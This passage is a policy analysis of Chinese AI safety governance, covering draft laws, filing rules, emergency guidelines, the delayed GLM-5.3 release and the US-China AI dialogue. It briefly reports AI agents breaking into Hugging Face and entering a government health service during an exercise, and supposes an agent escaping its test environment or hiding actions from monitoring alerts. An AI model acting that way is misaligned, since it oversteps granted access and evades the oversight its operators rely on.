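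In March, TC260 set up a working group for AI safety standards. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who had argued alongside Andrew Yao in 2024 for moving research towards safety. At the group's first meeting, he called for anticipating frontier risks. Wei Kai of CAICT, one of the vice-chairs, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. The priorities TC260 published in April include grading AI applications, agent safety and guardrails, but not registration by capability. If the group ever proposed such registration, Wei's position would be evidence of a route from the joint statements to official policy.

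### Draft laws and the missing AI law

China has no national AI law, which would be the natural place for the scientists' demands because it could bind every developer. Legal scholars have written several drafts. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) translates the first, by a group at CASS. Later drafts came from a group around the China University of Political Science and Law in 2024, a group at Nanjing University in April 2026, and Zhejiang University in October 2026.

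The older drafting groups have moved towards the scientists' concerns. In 2025 an updated draft added whistleblower protections and widened ethics reviews, according to AI Safety in China. Whistleblowers matter because an employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator that a company has hidden a bad test result. In early 2026 the CASS group outlined changes for a fourth version that would ask developers to monitor and assess risks and to take technical measures against catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or cascading failures. The group at the University of Political Science and Law called for frontier safety standards and accountability for extreme risks. The two groups increasingly share members.

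The Nanjing draft is only about 13 pages long and leaves most details to later regulations. It would ban certain uses, such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and class other activities as high-risk. One high-risk class depends on what a system can do, like the Oxford threshold, but the listed capabilities mostly describe power over information rather than the ability to self-replicate or design a weapon. They include large-scale dissemination, "social mobilization" and "deep synthesis" (the Chinese legal term for deepfakes).

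People in China disagree about whether a comprehensive AI law is desirable. In April 2026, state media published two articles opposing one on the grounds that "conditions are not ripe" and that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin of Peking University defend the practice of regulating particular sectors first and passing a national law once conditions allow. They argue that industries face very different risks and that courts, local laws and pilot programmes can provide experience.

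The legislature has been updating existing laws to cover AI. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Zhang Linghan, the lead author of one of the scholars' drafts, had cited that revision as an example of this approach. After the wording on AI in the legislative plans changed, she argued in essays covered by AI Safety in China that China's approach was evolving, not stalling.

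Regulating by sector makes sense for self-driving cars, because transport officials know about roads and crashes. But a general-purpose model still in training doesn't belong to any sector, so even very thorough Chinese sector rules could miss it. The Oxford signatories wanted supervision to begin during training.

Officials have promised a general AI law with growing urgency. In March 2026, the justice minister, He Rong, said that work on AI legislation would speed up. That summer, a spokesman for the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, called for faster progress on an AI law, stronger monitoring of risks, and a response to AI's effects on the economy and employment, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

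On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the same agency promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation (基础性综合性立法), along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) gives no date for a draft. These standards could cover training, which would bring Chinese rules much closer to the Oxford statement, but Wang didn't mention thresholds or proof of safety.

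Three days later, the legislature's Standing Committee ended a session without adopting an AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists a law on Antarctica and a revised Water Law among the bills the committee passed. The committee also ratified the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, so China has approved an international AI body before passing a general AI law at home.

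The scholars' influence on the eventual law is hard to predict. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025), many academic discussions seemed to have limited influence on policymaking, and the CAC was in no hurry to write new binding rules. The promises of 2026 suggest more urgency, but they come largely from an agency whose main responsibility is the economy.

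### Filing and registration

Companies in China already file both algorithms and generative AI services with the CAC. English-language writers often call this registration, but the Chinese term is *bei'an* (备案), usually translated as "filing". In the Chinese version of the Oxford statement, the scientists asked for *qiangzhi zhuce* (强制注册), "mandatory registration", which would collect information about different things than the filing system does.

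The 2023 regulation requires a safety assessment for generative AI services that can influence the public, which it describes as those with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力). A chatbot open to anyone would normally need an assessment, but a far more capable model used only by a company's own researchers would not, because it has no public to influence.

In February 2024 TC260 issued a document stating that the assessment should cover the training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. Jia Kai explains in a Tsinghua University policy brief, *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑*, that the document was not compulsory but gave companies and regulators a common reference. He considers it the first time a national body in China had specified what an assessment of AI algorithms should examine and by what standards. A national standard on the same subject took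 effect in November 2025.

The effect of these controls is most visible in how models answer political questions. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites tests in which leading Chinese models refused, evaded or gave state-aligned answers to questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping. Regulators don't appear to publish how many services they have turned down or why, so outsiders can't tell whether they have ever rejected a filing because of a dangerous capability.

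| | Chinese filing and assessment | Registration in the Oxford statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers of services that can influence or mobilise the public | Anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above the threshold |
| What triggers the duty | The service's possible effect on public opinion | The model's capability |
| What authorities look at | Training data, the model and safety measures, with much attention to content | Risk assessments, independent audits and evidence about red lines |
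| Models used only for research | Exempt | Included |
| Open-source models | Releasing the model is exempt | Copies and derivatives are included |

China deliberately exempts research and open-sourcing from its AI rules. In a *Science* article that AI Safety in China summarises, Chinese legal scholars and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek write that the rules focus on service providers and that the exemptions help AI development. They also warn that people could misuse open models in extremely harmful ways. They recommend "a more cautious approach" to frontier models and ask Chinese developers to provide better evidence of their safety measures.

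Zhi and Dai want to improve algorithm registration and security assessments over the next three to five years, and eventually to move them from administrative regulations into higher-level law. That would give the rules more legal force but wouldn't change what they cover. The existing system could still be a good base for what the scientists want, because companies are used to filing and officials are used to asking for documents. The CAC could fairly easily add questions about hacking, biological weapons or self-replication to its forms. It would also have to extend the duty to file to models that have no public users, which is a bigger change. So far, registration by capability is not official policy.

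### GLM-5.3 under both systems

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed the public release of the model's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. It also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai evaluated the model's safety during the delay with security partners the company had vetted.

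If Z.ai offers GLM-5.3 to the Chinese public as a chatbot, the filing rules require it to assess its training data, model and safeguards. A frank answer from the chatbot about Tiananmen could cause the company serious trouble. The rules exempt publishing the weights, even though a hacker would want the weights most, since anyone who has them can try to remove the safeguards. Z.ai itself decided to delay publishing the weights, and it chose the length of the delay and the partners.

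Under the Oxford proposals, Z.ai would have registered GLM-5.3 when the model was created, if the threshold covered hacking. Independent auditors would have compared the model's behaviour with the company's predictions. Z.ai would then have had to satisfy a regulator that the model would not cross a red line, such as the one in the Beijing statement against carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. If the evidence was still weak after two weeks, the delay would have continued.

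Z.ai's record gives some reason to trust its judgement, but not enough to make a regulator unnecessary. Under its earlier name, Zhipu, it was the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. The delay in 2026 shows that the company will hold back a model when it sees a specific danger, but a competitor with less money or more confidence might not.

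A regulator that blocked GLM-5.3's release to keep it from attackers would also have kept it from defenders. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

Once a model's weights are public, the Oxford proposals become much harder to apply. The signatories wanted governments to register every copy and derivative, and to be able to shut down all copies of a system that crosses a red line, but the CAC can't do either abroad. A Chinese regulator has real power over an open model only before its release, and China's filing rules don't require anyone to ask for permission then.

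## Incident warnings, emergency response and misuse by non-state groups

When a regulator can no longer keep a dangerous model away from attackers, governments can still warn each other and limit the damage. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, helps someone cause it, or comes close. For example, a chatbot might leak medical records, or a criminal might use a model to shut down a hospital's computers. An early-warning duty requires anyone who notices an incident, or signs that one is coming, to tell a particular authority quickly. An emergency plan sets out in advance who takes charge, what they may switch off and whom they must inform.

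These measures restrict a state less than prohibitions do, because it can go on building the AI it wants. A red line might force a government to hold back its leading company's best model while foreign rivals continue developing theirs. A duty to report incidents mainly exposes a government to embarrassment and requires it to share information. That information can be sensitive, since reporting an escaped AI agent also reveals what the country's agents can do and which safeguard failed. But a warning can be useful even between rivals, whereas a ban protects a country only if others obey it.

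### The Venice proposal for emergency preparedness

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists who met in Venice that September proposed that each state set up authorities able to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its own territory. Those authorities would then work together on a global contingency plan for severe cases.

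They would do this through Emergency Preparedness Agreements, which would commit them to model registration and disclosure, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. A tripwire is a sign, fixed in advance, that triggers a response. For instance, a developer might have to call the national authority the same day if a model copies itself in a test. The signatories thought catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time", so they wanted the preparations to go ahead however fast people expected AI to progress. They also proposed an international body to bring the authorities together.

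Some of their practical suggestions concern AI already in use, including central databases of AI incidents and reports on where critical systems rely on AI. An official who learns that a widely used model is faulty would urgently need to know whether it helps run a power grid.

Of the four commitments, registration would be a large change in most countries, while incident reporting mostly requires a phone line and staff to answer it. Two years later, China and the United States agreed on a channel for incidents but not on registration or tripwires.

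Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the founders of the dialogues, said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as references for their policies and regulations. He is quoted in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' account of the Venice meeting. Zhang was in a good position to know, but he had an interest in the dialogues' success and named no policy. His remark also predates the Chinese emergency guidelines of 2025 and the agreement of 2026, so it can't be evidence about either.

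### The London statement on cyberattacks and biological misuse

In London in April 2026, the signatories concentrated on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, which they defined as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies with the intent and capacity to cause harm. The definition excludes government hackers, which probably made it easier for American and Chinese signatories to agree.

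According to the full text that Tsinghua AIR published, they forecast that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, by about April 2027. They wrote that some damage was now likely because governments had been slow to prepare, but that urgent action could still prevent society-wide damage. Their main evidence was that frontier systems could complete weeks of an expert team's coding work in hours, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

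The forecast will be hard to score because the signatories didn't specify which capabilities count as "state-level". If a teenager used a model to shut down one small water company, readers could reasonably disagree about whether the forecast had come true. Intelligence agencies shared the scientists' urgency. CARE's *Intelligence agencies warn that AI is months away from causing havoc* (2026) quotes a joint statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks by the Five Eyes, the intelligence agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

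The most demanding of the London priorities is for governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing before a model's release and, where necessary, a delay. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" for this, not just voluntary commitments. During the delay, vetted defenders would get early access to the model to repair the flaws it finds. The signatories considered delays particularly important for open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release. Z.ai's voluntary delay of GLM-5.3 that August did much of what they had asked for.

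Other cybersecurity priorities would help regardless of which AI model an attacker used. Governments would protect hospitals, water systems and power grids, replace old software, and pay to rewrite code in languages that prevent common memory errors. They would also share signs of AI-enabled attacks with each other. The signatories welcomed cooperation between developers and Interpol.

They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They wrote that in two years, frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. By mid-2025, models could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. Making a weapon still takes more than this, because a person with an excellent protocol must also carry it out.

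The biological priorities include mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders, so that suppliers notice when a customer is ordering parts of a pathogen. The signatories proposed tiers of oversight modelled on biosafety levels, which determine how securely a laboratory must work. Authorities would get early access to models that might help people make biological weapons, and only vetted users would have access to the most dangerous capabilities and datasets until better defences exist.

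The signatories recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models. They thought this could slow the spread of such knowledge but would not be enough for long. TC260's September 2025 framework had already asked developers to exclude sensitive data on biological and other weapons.

Chinese diplomats had also raised misuse by non-state groups before the London meeting. AI Safety in China reports that Ma Zhaoxu, a vice minister of foreign affairs, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that major powers should cooperate to keep terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. The London signatories gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination, so on this point they were asking for cooperation that China had already called for.

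The English version of the statement describes trillions of dollars and millions of lives as at risk, while the official Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like an error in translating large numbers rather than a difference of opinion.

### Emergency response inside China

Xi had already asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response at the Politburo session of April 2025, more than a year before his Shanghai speech. Zhang Jun made a similar request to the Security Council before IDAIS existed. The general idea is ordinary emergency management applied to a new technology. The national emergency response plan, revised in 2025, also mentions AI among the risks officials should prepare for.

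TC260 gave companies more practical instructions on 22 September 2025, when it published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. As AI Safety in China summarises them, they cover three types of incident:

- harmful or illegal content
- leaks, tampering and other damage to data
- cyberattacks, including tampering with a model.

A company grades each incident on a four-level scale, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The top level covers, for example, large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. A mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level lower.

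Before an incident, the company should appoint a response team, hold drills and decide whom it must notify of a problem. It should monitor its model's inputs, outputs, parameters and traffic in real time, with automatic alerts. During an incident, it should contain the damage, perhaps by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators if the incident is significant. Afterwards, it should review what happened and update its plans.

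If a chatbot explains to a user how to break into a water company's network, the guidelines fit the case well, because they list sharing hacking techniques as an example of harmful content. The provider can suspend the service, call the regulator and retrain the model. But the guidelines don't mention loss of control. If an AI agent left its test environment and attacked the water company on its own, the response team would have to improvise, perhaps by treating its own agent as an outside attacker.

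The omission is striking because, only a week earlier, TC260 had published a framework that describes AI copying itself and seeking power. The drafters presumably wanted guidelines that companies could use immediately, and companies leak data much more often than they lose control of agents. AI Safety in China argues that the same procedures could later serve for more extreme risks. That seems right for response, since a company that already has someone authorized to switch off a model at any hour mainly needs to give that person new instructions. It is less convincing for detection, because a model that hides its actions may not set off the alerts.

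China has an official counterpart to the scientists' proposal for incident reporting and contingency plans, but it started from existing rules for cybersecurity incidents. The guidelines contain nothing distinctive to the Venice statement, such as tripwires for dangerous capabilities, so the two count as parallel.

### The agreements with the United States in 2026

American and Chinese officials held a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two countries' leaders reached their understanding on nuclear weapons that autumn, but two years then passed without formal talks about AI risks. During President Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026, the two presidents agreed to establish an intergovernmental AI dialogue. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* covers this restart.

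China's Foreign Ministry announced the dialogue without describing its subject. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors, who had worried the London signatories a month earlier. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing presented the dialogue as an official outcome of the summit, while Washington had issued no parallel statement.

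Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. On 7 September, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning would not confirm a report that they were due in the middle of the month and said only that the two sides were in contact about AI, according to 华侨网. The talks took place as part of trade negotiations. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesman describes them as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

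A few days later Xi made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
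| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence", but that the Chinese announcement kept the old one. The wording is otherwise so similar that officials probably agreed on it together. "Super intelligence" is also Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't limit the talks to superintelligence in Zeng Yi's sense.

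Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents count, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure in the other for an attack.

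A strict threshold for incident warnings would leave out cases like one from June 2026, when a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would certainly have wanted a call, but Washington could have argued that an intrusion without stolen records was not serious enough to require one. A looser threshold might produce so many alerts that officials stopped reading them carefully.

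It is also unclear who in each government could answer a technical question. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test advanced models mostly lack the power to make decisions about them, and the people with that power lack the knowledge. Diplomats and White House staff led the Geneva talks of 2024, and that channel did not continue after the change of president. The new dialogue came out of trade talks. 华尔街见闻 reports that when a reporter asked in October when it would first meet and at what level, Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible Chinese department, which suggests that the Foreign Ministry is not in charge. The Venice signatories had imagined AI safety authorities calling each other, but so far the main participants are economic officials.

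Chinese officials have described the dialogue more broadly than Bessent has. On 28 September, another Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to continue exchanges with the United States on AI and stressed the central role of the UN, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi wants the two countries to keep AI under human control and to discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide. An alert channel between the two governments would be a modest start toward these goals.

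### The November round

Bessent described his expectations for November in a speech at a dinner in New York on the 10th. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November, was to advance the dialogue. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that Xie called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture, but only Bessent described plans for the AI talks.

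On 17 November, the day before the summit, the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the only reported AI result of the summit. It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue held a separate session in November, or whether officials settled who would staff the alert channel and when to use it.

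### What Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong proposed

Two Chinese scholars published detailed ideas for the dialogue at the time of the May summit. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote on 12 May that a sweeping framework for cooperation was unrealistic. Xiao wanted China and the United States to work on narrow issues where they clearly share the risk, and warned that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Two days later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insisted on reciprocity, writing that both sides should share their methods and that China would not accept assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

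AI Safety in China summarises both sets of proposals. The table compares the main ones with the September announcements and Bessent's account of what he expected in November.

| Proposal | Made by | September announcements | Bessent in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Xiao and Cai | Agreed | Either side should alert the other quickly |
| Exchanges on evaluating models | Xiao and Cai | Not mentioned | Expected |
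| Joint or parallel exercises | Xiao | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Shared terms and risk frameworks | Xiao | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Exchanges on detecting deepfakes and tracing content | Cai | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| A place for developing countries | Cai | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The governments have accepted the channel, which both scholars proposed and which was the easiest proposal to announce. Xiao's exercises would probably do more to make the channel useful. If officials in Beijing and Washington rehearsed a case in which a Chinese AI agent accidentally attacked an American hospital, they would soon learn whether they agreed on what counts as an incident and who should answer the call. They would also learn whether they understood each other's terms, which matters because one side calls the technology SI.

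### Scientists' influence or new models

There is a reasonable case that the scientists influenced the US-China agreement. The Venice signatories proposed incident reporting between governments 20 months before the May summit. Fu Ying, who signed in Venice, leads the Tsinghua centre where Xiao works, and in February 2026 she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. She could plausibly have brought the joint statement's ideas into the policy debate just before the summit. But the announcements do not cite the scientists or use any distinctive phrase of theirs, and governments hardly needed scientists to suggest a hotline, since Washington and Moscow had one in the Cold War.

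A rival explanation is that new models with strong hacking abilities pushed both governments to talk. The evidence for this is good on the US side. In May, Bessent said he aimed to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The following month, the US government set up a voluntary process in which developers may give it up to 30 days' access to a model before release, so that agencies can secretly assess its hacking abilities. It also restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable model over what The American Conservative describes as concerns about cyberattacks. By July, the Paris Peace Forum (2026) was calling attackers' use of AI an industrial-scale capability.

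There is some evidence on the Chinese side too. On 13 May, the day Trump's visit began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, published an essay on relations with the United States. The essay argued that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue and gave Mythos, another Anthropic model, as an example.

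The new models explain the change in the American position better than they explain the Chinese position, which had been fairly steady. Xi told Trump in October 2025 that the two countries had good prospects for cooperation on AI, but the American side did not acknowledge that AI had come up. That autumn Li Yan, who directs CICIR's work on technology and cybersecurity, warned that great powers without ways to manage a crisis could misjudge each other and end up in confrontation. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the AI dialogue to resume. TC260's emergency guidelines also came out well before the summit, so the models of 2026 can't explain them.

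Trade politics probably mattered as well. The leaders announced the channel together with tariff reductions and plans for better military communication, and an alert system is easy to add to a friendly summit. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

The scientists' influence and the new models partly overlap as explanations for the talks. CICIR based its argument partly on the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a co-founder of IDAIS. Scientists may therefore have helped officials understand the implications of the new models, even if the models prompted the talks. The London statement is less likely to have played this role, because its signatories were reacting to the same models and Zhang's institute published the text only on 27 May, after the presidents had agreed to talk.

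The incident channel therefore parallels the Venice proposal, but it does not include the London signatories' central demand for legally binding thresholds that would delay the release of dangerous models. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow AI development.

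## Limits on computing power and the pace of development

Some Chinese scientists have signed appeals that would slow AI development, along with milder requests that readers easily mistake for the same thing.

A government could grant any one of their four requests without the others. Officials could monitor data centres without restricting their use. A company that spends a third of its research budget on safety can still train new models with the rest. A pause stops some kinds of training for a set time, while a ban on superintelligence lasts until certain conditions are met but does not restrict ordinary AI.

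| Request | Wording | Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor data centres | "Governments should monitor large-scale data centers" (Oxford statement, October 2023) | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang |
| Spend more on safety | "a minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D" (Oxford statement) | The same four |
| Pause training | "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" (open letter, March 2023) | Zeng Yi |
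| Ban superintelligence | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" (statement, October 2025) | Reportedly Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, among others |

Zhang Hongjiang chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence when he signed in Oxford. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. According to MIRI, Zeng signed the pause letter.

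### Monitoring data centres

The Oxford signatories discuss data centres in only half a sentence. The text that CHAI published doesn't define "large-scale" or propose any limit on computing power. The Chinese version's word for monitoring is *jiance* (监测), which means observing or measuring.

Monitoring would mainly support model registration, which the same signatories proposed. Registration depends on developers to come forward, but a large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks and uses a great deal of electricity. An inspector can estimate the run's size by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each and the time they run. If 20,000 chips each perform 400 trillion operations a second for 90 days, the total is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly three times what outside researchers estimate for GPT-4. A developer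 who had registered only a small model would have to explain the discrepancy.

Measuring computing power shows how big a training run is, but not what the model can do. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a threshold that covers the intended models one year may miss models just as capable the next. A company could also avoid its own government's monitoring by renting chips in another country.

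### What a third of a research budget would mean

The signatories asked leading developers to commit a third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". In their paper on managing extreme AI risks, Bengio and colleagues, who include Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, also asked large companies and public funders to commit at least a third. The Beijing signatories repeated the request. They included Zhipu AI's chief executive, so it is fair to check whether Zhipu meets it.

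Zhipu spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. A third of that is about 730 million yuan (around £80 million), which is more than twice the company's revenue that year and more than the initial annual budget of Britain's government safety institute.

The rule would have slowed Zhipu less than these figures suggest, because its budget was growing fast. The company spent about 1.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. At that rate, the two thirds left for other work would come to about 2.1 billion yuan a year, nearly as much as the whole 2024 budget. A fixed share for safety slows a fast-growing company's growth but doesn't stop it from building stronger models.

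The part of the request about public funding is harder to work out, because the Chinese government doesn't seem to publish a total for its spending on AI safety research. An official applying the one-third rule would first have to add up what the state already spends.

That official would also have to decide what counts as *anquan*. The word is so broad that a company could plausibly include the staff who keep its chatbot from discussing Tiananmen, or the engineers who protect its servers from hackers. Zhipu could then get close to a third without funding any research into whether people can control a highly capable model. The signatories described the research they had in mind, such as aligning models with their designers' intentions and making them robust against attackers and rare failures, but they let companies decide what to include.

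### A pause and a prohibition

The pause letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then the most capable public model. Developers could then resume unless governments decided otherwise. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't act quickly.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". A company could keep improving its translation software or coding agents as long as it was not building superintelligence. But the statement doesn't give a capability test or a figure for computing power, so a developer who improves a general-purpose model step by step may not know which step is the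 last permitted one.

The conditions are demanding. If most scientists agree with Zeng that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough, the prohibition would last until someone finds one.

Bengio and colleagues took a middle course in their paper. They wanted governments to be ready to halt a model's development if testers found worrying capabilities in it. This is much closer to the red lines in the Beijing statement than to a general pause.

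### Computing power in Chinese policy

Chinese officials treat computing power as infrastructure to be built and shared, like railways or power lines. The revised Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting it. The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan sets out how AI should spread through science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. Several cities give companies vouchers to spend on computing power. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that local governments also attract AI businesses with funding and lower rents.

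No published official text appears to cap developers' computing power for safety reasons, require anyone to monitor data centres for dangerous training runs, or set a minimum share of research spending for safety. TC260's risk grades don't depend on computing power either. Planners do restrict data centres for other reasons, for instance by setting energy-efficiency targets for new ones.

The nearest official proposal is in an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. He called for an AI security supervision platform that would monitor risks and give early warnings, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Such a platform could collect data on large training runs, but the newspaper's summary doesn't mention them. Chen also called for specific laws on AI research, development and use, and for more research into computing chips.

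Officials could find the largest training runs using records similar to ones that already seem to exist. Chen put China's AI use at more than 140 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day by June 2026, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界, so someone is evidently tracking national use. Cities that hand out vouchers also presumably know which companies redeem them. For now, both data-centre monitoring for safety and the one-third share are unofficial ideas in China.

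### The American proposal and the state security minister's essay

The pace of AI development became a diplomatic dispute on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei (2026) wrote, so that work on preventing risks can catch up. He expected that progress would still seem fast. This is a fifth kind of request, to slow down without stopping. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon endorsed it.

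*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also used the essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. He wrote that if America carried out these measures well, they would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". But he accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China.

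Chen's essay appeared the next day in a magazine published by the CAC. Some foreign outlets reported its warnings together with Beijing's dismissal of the American appeals (e.g. Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen was probably not replying to Amodei, since a minister's essay takes more than a day to prepare.

Chen listed six risks: political subversion, cyberattacks, espionage, other countries' technological monopolies, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. He did not list AI escaping human control. Under monopolies, he accused certain countries of using national security as a justification for holding others back through entity lists, technology controls and closed ecosystems. He therefore counted restrictions on China's access to technology among the dangers of AI, whereas Amodei had proposed them as part of the protection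 against those dangers.

The essay is also a plan for faster development. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls for nationwide resources to bring about a "systemic leap" in China's AI capabilities. He wants innovation to be the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement. He does not argue for caution about speed, which is notable for a minister whose job is to look for threats.

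### Beijing's replies

The nationalist tabloid *Global Times* attacked Amodei's proposal in an editorial on 13 September, calling the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the Chinese version, reposted as 北京日报's *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026), the newspaper accepted that fast-moving AI has brought all of humanity real safety risks and a danger of losing control. It objected that Amodei wanted to choke off China's supply of technology first and negotiate a joint slowdown afterwards.

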